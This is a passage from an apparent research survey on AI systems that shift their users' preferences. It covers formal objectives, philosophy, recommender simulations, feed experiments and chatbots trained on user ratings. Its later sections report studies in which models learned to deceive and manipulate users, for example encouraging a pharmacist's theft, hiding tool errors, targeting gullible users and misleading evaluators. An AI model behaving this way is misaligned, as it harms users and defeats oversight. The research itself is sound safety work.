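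ParetoUD tries to avoid taking sides. Its main requirement is unambiguous desirability, which a policy π meets if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where EU_θ is the expected total rating from the version of the person with cognitive state θ. In effect, every version has a veto. Each time the system shows conspiracy theories, it replaces a step the original Bob would rate at +10 with one he would rate at −100. Even one such step costs him 110 points, so he vetoes every policy that includes one. The tired Diana vetoes every nudge for the same reason, and the unhappy poet vetoes any encouragement for Derek.

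The requirement does sometimes allow the system to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career, although the requirement doesn't determine which.

Such agreement will often be missing, partly because the definition requires it from every version of the person that some policy could produce. Suppose a tutoring system could teach so badly that a pupil came to hate lessons. The ratings from that version of the pupil would count against good lessons, even if the tutor would never teach that badly. The more ways a system can change people, the more versions of them could disagree.

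Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only acceptable policy, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a feed that would only convert Bob, but less so for Diana's trainer, whose purpose is to get her to exercise.

### Changing selves in philosophy

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone applied it to AI. Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives timelessly, giving no special place to the present. According to Carroll and colleagues, he rejected this as a practical possibility because people always evaluate from a particular time. Parfit also discussed a present-aim theory of rationality, under which people should act on what they want now. That theory roughly corresponds to initial reward.

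L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience (2014) deals with experiences that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is a common example. People deciding whether to have a child can't safely rely on their present preferences, which may not last. They can't rely on their future preferences either, because they don't yet know what it would be like to have them. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for such decisions. An AI assistant deciding for them would have no better basis, however well it predicted the change.

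Richard Pettigrew (2019) is more hopeful and proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves against one another. Suppose we give Bob's conspiracy-theorist self a weight of w and his original self a weight of 1 − w. A step of conspiracy theories is then worth 200w − 100, and a step of inaction is worth 10 − 110w. Converting Bob therefore scores higher than inaction when w is above about 0.35.

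The same threshold applies to Diana. A designer who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to give Bob's conspiracy-theorist self a low weight and Diana's energetic self a high one, but nothing in the ratings justifies the difference. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

Philosophers have also debated nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein (2019) propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Bob's conversion passes this test, because he is delighted with it after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew (2022) objects that a nudge can pass by manipulating the person's judgement, and suggests requiring approval before and after. That rules out converting Bob, who objects beforehand, and making Derek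 a poet, which he regrets afterwards. It also has the drawback of ruling out the nudge to Diana. Unambiguous desirability shares this drawback, because it extends Pettigrew's test from single nudges to whole policies.

### The case for influence and the case for limits

People often seek out influence. They hire teachers and therapists in order to change, and a tutor who had no effect on any pupil would be useless. Good arguments change people too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with effects that lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and a rule that gave a committed conspiracy theorist a veto over all influence would have prevented the change.

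Trying to preserve someone's values can itself influence those values. Tomašev and colleagues model an assistant that keeps a running estimate M of a user's values V. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant acts on M, so it pulls the user back towards their past values with strength α. The user also learns from experience, which pulls V with strength w towards E, the values that would serve them best in current conditions.

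Suppose conditions drift at a steady speed v, and leave out social pressure and random changes. The assistant's estimate then settles at a distance v/λ behind the user's values, and its pull leaves the user behind current conditions by

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. With the assistant, it is three times as large when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. The user may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both have fallen behind.

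Tomašev and colleagues assume that some values suit the conditions best and that people do better by holding them, so every failure to adapt looks like a loss in their model. They say they are not making an ethical claim, and they accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. But the model shows how an assistant that keeps acting on someone's former values can slow changes the person would otherwise make.

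The main reason to limit influence is that once it succeeds, the person can no longer judge it independently. After the system has converted Bob, his approval is no evidence that converting him was a good idea. People also may not know when they are being influenced. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Companies may profit from such shifts. Carroll and colleagues point out that their eight objectives all assume a designer who cares only about the user's welfare, and that commercial pressure makes the problem worse.

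Both sides could accept a rule that allowed only some kinds of influence. In *Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. The series then distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate change by how the change comes about, not by whether the new values are good.

Ammann gives the example of a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz just as much after joining a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Unlike her, he directed the change himself and could have stopped at any time. Ammann proposes these two features as a starting point for deciding whether such a change is legitimate. Someone whose video feed gradually turns them into a jazz fan falls in between, because they could stop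 watching but never set out to change.

On this view, we would want to know whether Diana hired the trainer and can switch it off, and whether Bob ever asked to see conspiracy theories. The dynamic-reward model cannot directly include such facts, because its reward functions rate only what happens in the world. Carroll and colleagues say that letting them also rate changes between reward functions might capture legitimacy better.

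A test of process would also rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, since nobody would have directed their own change. Ammann accepts this loss in order to avoid much worse changes. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either, so inaction isn't automatically safe.

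It can be hard to tell from data why people's judgements changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements shift gradually as they answer more questions. They may have stopped thinking through all the information, in which case a developer might prefer their earlier answers. They may instead have been working out what they believe, which makes the later answers the better guide. A developer has to know which happened before deciding how to train on the answers.

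In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose relying less on preferences and aligning an assistant with the standards of its role, much as people expect different conduct from a personal trainer and a newspaper. Part of a trainer's job is to nag, so such standards could allow the nudges to Diana without allowing a feed to convert Bob. They argue that much existing training already works this way, because the people who compare chatbot responses often apply standards such as harmlessness instead of their own tastes. Somebody still has to write the standards, but they can do so before the system has influenced any particular user.

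### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping people's preferences, so designers should control how they do it. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. It says the system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within several limits on how it may change that person's preferences.

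The constraint they call bounded influence sets a limit on preference change. It compares the person's average preferences under the system's policy π with their average preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where d measures distance. A policy is allowed if

$$\sum_{t} \Delta(t) \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}.$$

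B is a budget for total influence, and δ_max is meant to limit how fast preferences change. Unlike ParetoUD, this constraint lets a system act even when some version of the person objects, as long as the change is small.

The formulas don't quite match these aims. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would stay at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tutoring system raises it to 0.5. The gap of 0.3 counts again at every step for as long as it lasts. After ten steps, this one improvement has used 3 units of the system's budget, and a longer-lasting benefit would use more.

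The second limit also restricts how large the gap can get, not how fast it grows. If δ_max were 0.1, the pupil's interest could rise to 0.3 overnight or over a year but could never reach 0.4. Limiting the speed would require a cap on how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

Comparing averages leaves another loophole. Suppose a system tosses a coin and makes a political moderate either strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing. The average of the two possible outcomes is still moderate, so the measured influence is zero. The definition Carroll and colleagues use would detect this because it compares all the probabilities. Developers could fix each of these problems with a better formula.

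The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran leave it open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Suppose a good human tutor would raise the pupil's interest from 0.2 to 0.6. If the baseline is inaction, a system that does the same has an influence of 0.4, which counts against its budget. If the baseline is the tutor, that system has zero influence, while one that leaves the pupil alone uses up budget with an influence of 0.4.

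Bob and Diana show the same difficulty. With inaction as the baseline and equal limits, their systems get the same allowance, which permits some conspiracy theories and restricts useful exercise. Using a human personal trainer as Diana's baseline would give the result most people want, but only because the designer has already decided that Diana ought to exercise. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. They present the framework as a way to make such value judgements explicit, which it does, but designers still have to make them.

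Their other constraints may separate the cases better. One requires that the person, judging by their final preferences, endorse what happened. This protects Derek, who regrets becoming a poet, but it has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That would stop it from teaching Bob false theories while leaving Diana's trainer free to nudge her, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether either person's earlier or later preferences should count.

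This constraint uses information that the ratings leave out. It works only where reliable evidence can settle the facts, and Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from it. They also haven't tested it or specified how to measure the errors. It doesn't help in Derek's case, because he may be right about everything a poet's life involves and still change his mind once he is living it.

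## Recommender systems that shift their users

Recommender systems choose many of the posts, videos and articles people see, and most of them learn from those people's clicks. This makes them an obvious place to look for a system that changes its users to raise its score. Discussions of them often conflate three claims: that feeds change people, that the training objective rewards changing them, and that a feed in use has learned to change them for that reward. Any of these can be true without the next. For example, a feed full of crime news may frighten its readers without making them click more. Even if frightened readers would click more, the system may never have learned to frighten them.

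Early work tested these ideas on simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could read directly. Later field experiments changed real users' feeds and surveyed the users, but they compared different feeds rather than different ways of training the recommender.

### A news site that narrows its audience

Krueger and colleagues followed their unit tests with a toy news site that has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Two numbers then change. Write g for the loyalty of that type of user and W for its interest in the top article:

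$$g \leftarrow g + 0.03\,W, \qquad W \leftarrow W + 0.003.$$

The first rule makes users more likely to return if they like what they see. A user type with a steady interest of 0.5 gains 1.5 in loyalty over 100 visits, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely to visit, relative to a type whose loyalty stayed the same. The second rule makes users more interested in whatever the site shows them. The simulation then rescales each type's interests to a fixed overall length, so a growing interest in one topic shrinks the others.

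The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict the next click, with no credit for later clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which ranked the learners by accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users sooner. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Context swapping, which had worked in the unit tests, did not noticeably reduce the drift.

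Better predictions could themselves cause more drift, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They concluded that only fairly strong predictors can learn to respond to the incentive. That seems plausible, but accuracy is an imperfect basis for comparison here because a narrower audience is also easier to predict.

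Any recommender would shift users in this simulation, because the rules make whatever it shows more popular. Krueger and colleagues stress this, and call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". Their results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users, and on that mix changing faster than people's interests. The experiment is therefore no evidence that real feeds change people, but it does show that the choice of training method can increase the drift, which is consistent with the unit tests. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulation to test a training objective that ignores gains from shifting users.

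### Forecasting a shift before release

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules for how their simulated users change, but a real platform doesn't know those rules. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning them from the records platforms already keep of what each user saw and chose.

Their model describes a user's preferences at time t by a list of numbers, u, and an item by another list, x. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the user's engagement with the item, written x · u. The method also assumes a formula for how people choose:

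$$P(\text{user picks } x) \propto e^{\beta\, x \cdot u},$$

taken over the items on offer. A larger β means less random choices. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a guess about their current preferences, and the formula turns that guess into a prediction of the next click. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the clicks in the records. Nobody has to observe a preference directly, although the result depends on having roughly the right formula.

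To forecast what a new recommender would do, the researchers start with a real user's history and use the network to estimate that user's preferences. The new recommender picks a list of items, and the model simulates a click and adds it to the history. Repeating this many times for many users lets the researchers estimate, before anyone has used the recommender, how it would shift users' preferences.

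The developer then has to decide which changes to worry about. The paper lists a few "safe shifts" and treats large departures from them as suspect, rather than defining bad shifts. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which the paper calls a natural preference shift. This random recommender gives a feed a workable inaction baseline, though a rough one, because a random feed influences people too.

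The penalised objective scores each item three times, with equal weight:

$$x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}.$$

Suppose a feed has turned someone into a fan of celebrity gossip. They now rate a gossip story 0.9, but would have rated it 0.2 both at the start and after a random feed. These three ratings add up to a score of 1.3. A gardening story rated 0.6 in all three cases scores 1.8, so the feed does better by showing the gardening story.

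Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who start with similar tastes. These users choose less randomly when their tastes are in either of two regions of the space of possible tastes, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's argument that predictable users are more profitable. The table shows total engagement for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

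| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes their earlier selves wouldn't share. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations have slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevents this shift but reduces engagement by about 30%, which is a large loss, although the paper calls it slight. The penalised recommender gets only about 8% less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one. The myopic recommender shifts users in the same direction, but less far, despite having no reward for doing so.

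A real developer would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. It estimated the penalised recommender's total score on the three measures at 15.15, close to the true 15.52. But it estimated the unpenalised one's at 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The model therefore greatly overestimated the recommender that a developer most needs to catch, perhaps because that recommender takes users furthest from anything in the records.

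Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users. Their study therefore supports the claim that a long-horizon objective can reward changing users, and it provides a way to look for the effect. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders exert.

### Polarising first and profiting later

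Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a causal definition of the behaviour. They imagine two students who click on the same three articles about campus politics. One is interested in politics, and the other has friends in the photos. The click records match, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about national politics next. A causal influence diagram therefore needs a node, θ, for interests that the record doesn't capture. The worrying path is

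$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1},$$

where A is the recommendation, S is the click record and R is the reward.

User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences, θ, which roughly means that the incentive is present. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This is a much better test than looking for a change in users, because it concerns what the system does and why. However, it is slightly too broad, because a myopic system that merely kept up with changing tastes could also make different recommendations in the two worlds.

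Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the user as part of the environment, so in their terms shifting the user's tastes is not reward tampering. The distinction matters in practice because some remedies for reward tampering require that the system's observations contain no information about the thing being protected. Those remedies don't suit a recommender, which needs information about users' tastes to recommend anything useful.

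In the simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing post shown to that user multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Left-wing posts raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts in the same way.

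Suppose each right-wing post multiplies a strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts then raise that chance from 40% to the 75% ceiling. Those seven posts get 0.7 clicks on average, where seven left-wing posts would have got 2.8. The remaining 23 posts are left-wing and get 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95, compared with 12 if all 30 posts were left-wing.

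The recommender was trained with Q-learning, and its policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out content to learn the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing and right-wing users mostly posts from the opposing side, although few of these posts got clicks. It spent the second half showing them posts they now agreed with more strongly. For centrists, it simply showed centrist posts. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in the training population.

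Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder policy, which recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards, and they take this as a sign that the recommender had a safer option and still learned to polarise. The comparison is weaker than it looks because ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarises users, as a side effect of its random exploration.

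This is the clearest of the three demonstrations that a learner can find a way to change people and benefit later. The learner was simple and guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, a guarantee that the large networks used by platforms don't have.

### What the simulations assume

In all three simulations, exposure changes users' tastes, but the rule for how differs. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, people grow to like what they see, so a left-wing reader who sees right-wing articles becomes more interested in them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, the same articles push that reader further left. Carroll and colleagues' users drift towards the tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. A strategy learned under one of these rules could backfire under another.

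Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research into polarisation, but the evidence is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that field experiments which showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. The simulations show what a learner would do if people changed in a given way, but we need experiments on real feeds to find out whether people do change that way, and by how much.

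### Switching real feeds on and off

The largest set of experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a partnership between Meta and outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random sample of consenting users from the algorithmic feed to one showing the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw noticeably different content. After three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge or on how polarised they were, either on issues or in their feelings about the parties.

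Two related experiments on Facebook also found no significant effect on political attitudes. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that this second experiment found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance.

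These serious null results count against the idea that feeds rapidly reshape people's politics. But three months may be too short, and participants still saw posts from friends who were using the algorithmic feed. Iyer also quotes the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's agenda-setting had affected the researchers' independence.

Another limit is that the experiments took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it, perhaps for years, so any change it had caused might have persisted. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand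 and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points. Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
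| Lacks a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political opinions. It had no significant effect on party identification or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so some of the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off may come from differences between the people.

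This is good evidence that a deployed feed can change what people think. It also comes close to auto-induced distributional shift, because the accounts people follow help determine what they see and click on later. But it doesn't show that X's algorithm gained from the change in opinion. The algorithm could have promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news outlets just because users, with the opinions they already had, clicked more on conservative posts.

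The pattern also differs from the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. A recommender that pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right would increase polarisation and might leave average opinion unchanged. X's algorithm moved average opinion without changing affective polarisation. This pattern looks more like the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which everyone moved towards the same place, although a feed that simply favoured one side would also have that effect.

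A feed can also change users' behaviour without changing their tastes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed in which users saw only prominent accounts they had already retweeted. Engagement fell on average and became more evenly spread across those accounts, only because the users' attention had shifted.

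### Reordering posts without the platform's help

Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

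The ranking changed people here, but the researchers designed it for that purpose, so the result isn't evidence of what X's own system had learned. It also gives little support to the idea that making people hostile increases engagement. People reshared and favourited posts more often when they saw more hostile posts and less often when they saw fewer, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

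In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, their extension applied one of five alternative rankings, such as one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

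The rise on X suggests that a platform can keep users without polarising them. It doesn't settle whether polarised users click more, because the new rankings changed both the posts and users' opinions, and these experiments measured only the combined effect on clicks.

They also mostly measured political attitudes, whereas the simulations model what people like to click on. A feed could turn a reader of long articles into a watcher of short videos without affecting their politics, and most of these surveys would miss it.

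### What would show that a feed has learned to do this

None of these experiments shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users because doing so increases its reward, but the possibility is plausible. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which can reward effects on users' later behaviour. Even if a company trained its rankers on single clicks, choosing between versions by their engagement over several weeks could favour those that change users.

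A two-stage experiment could show whether changing users leads them to click more. The platform would give two random groups different feeds for several months, then give both the same feed. If one group clicked more in the second stage, the difference would have to come from the first stage's effect on users.

To find out whether a ranker has learned to exploit its influence on users' tastes, a company would need to run a version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's test. It could build a model of its users, as Carroll and colleagues did, and train a long-horizon ranker on it twice, once with preferences that respond to the feed and once with preferences that don't. It would also need to train a myopic ranker on the responsive users, to see how much of any difference comes from keeping up with their changing tastes. It would be strong evidence of exploitation if the long-horizon ranker gave up likely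 clicks to show posts that shift users' tastes, but only when those tastes could shift.

The model of users could be wrong, and in Carroll and colleagues' tests it was least accurate for the recommender that manipulated people. So the company would have to check the result against real users, by withholding the suspect posts from a random group and comparing what the two groups later clicked on. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but for these tests they would need the platform's training code, its definition of reward and its records of which users saw which posts.

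## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot writes its own replies and can fit them to the user, whereas a news feed can only choose among posts that other people wrote. Chatbots also often ask users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If a developer trains the chatbot on those ratings, the person it talks to also decides how well it did.

A user may give a reply a thumbs-up because it helped, because they wrongly believe it helped, or because it changed what they wanted. The thumbs-up looks the same in the training data in all three cases, so training reinforces whatever behavior earned it. Researchers call feedback "gameable" if a system can get better ratings by misleading or manipulating the rater.

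Developers have long trained chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, who can also make mistakes. But a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It has more information about a user, from the conversation and sometimes from stored notes on earlier ones. Companies still have good reasons to use user ratings, which cost nothing to collect and track what keeps customers happy.

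### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

Their method was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. Many training methods need two replies to the same message and a judgement of which is better. KTO needs only single replies, each labelled good or bad, which is the form that thumbs-up data take. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give it than a reference copy of the model is, and let z be the model's average drift from that copy. Training then raises

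$$\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) \text{ for good replies}, \qquad \sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big) \text{ for bad ones},$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model can drift. Good replies become more likely and bad ones less likely, and the push weakens for replies whose probability has already changed a lot.

In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. One pass of KTO then trained the model, using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. The updated model started the next round. A company could run the same loop with real people by releasing each version and retraining it on users' ratings.

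The experiment had four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling or hotel reservations, with 128,000 starting prompts in all.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit they want to continue | Encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | A request that fails because of a tool error they can't see | No mention of the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or cast doubt on the trip |
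| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid notice. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

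Much of this behaviour is closer to fooling users than to changing them. The pharmacist already wanted encouragement, and the traveller would be furious to learn that there was no ticket. Williams and colleagues therefore prefer the term "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. Two of the learned behaviours do resemble the bedside monitor's alarm, though. A model that talks someone out of a trip no longer has to make a booking it can't make. In action advice, the model steers people into an experience that makes them rate it more generously for the rest of the conversation.

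### When only 2% of users are gameable

Not everyone who discusses an addiction with a chatbot would reward it for encouraging the addiction, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of simulated user in the therapy setting. The chatbot's notes described gameable users, who would reward such encouragement, as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

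Some invented ratings show why a small minority is enough.

| Reply | Rating from the other 98% | Rating from the gameable 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages the habit | 8 | 3 |
| Encourages the habit | 2 | 9 |

A model that discourages everyone averages 7.90, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02. If a fraction q of users are gameable, encouraging only them adds 6q to the average from discouraging everyone, which is a gain however small q is. The other users' good judgement doesn't protect the gameable users, because the model can give the two groups different replies.

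What does protect them is the model's inability to tell who they are. Suppose the model thinks a user is gameable with probability p. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 3p + 8(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.5.$$

Hiding the model's notes may not keep p low. Williams and colleagues ran further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When they removed the revealing character traits but left a difference in favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and to behave well with those who liked blue. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the model had to infer from the conversation which kind it was facing. It was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

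The average rating rises by only 0.12 points in the invented example, and noise in a real training run might obscure a gain that small. A developer would certainly struggle to notice the problem, since average satisfaction rises and nearly every conversation looks fine.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

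Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases.

In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users were still unhappy to hear about errors, so the model could get better ratings by changing what they wanted. Users who decide to stay home may never learn that there was an error, whereas they would discover a false confirmation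 at the airport.

Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the harmful behaviour because they didn't contain the cues that triggered it. Training often left scores unchanged on a toxicity benchmark and two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as the original. When safety data was mixed into the training, the model scored better on the benchmarks but still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting.

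Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments, including bargaining, sales and sorting email. They varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated when they had permission to. Across the first five environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are too few to rule out a modest tendency that holds across settings, and the study did not train any of them on ratings. The results still give developers a reason to test for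 manipulation in the settings where people will use a model.

Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. This fits the argument that training can select for reward without producing a system that aims at reward. The evidence is weak, though, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations.

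The simulations have other limits, the most important being that no real person gave any of the ratings. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out pleasantly. The horizon was only one or two turns. Runs with horizons of up to ten turns were too unstable to produce much more harm, so the study doesn't show whether a model would learn to change someone slowly over many conversations.

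### Misleading human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the results of training. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. Rewards for answers came from models of human ratings, including ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

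The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

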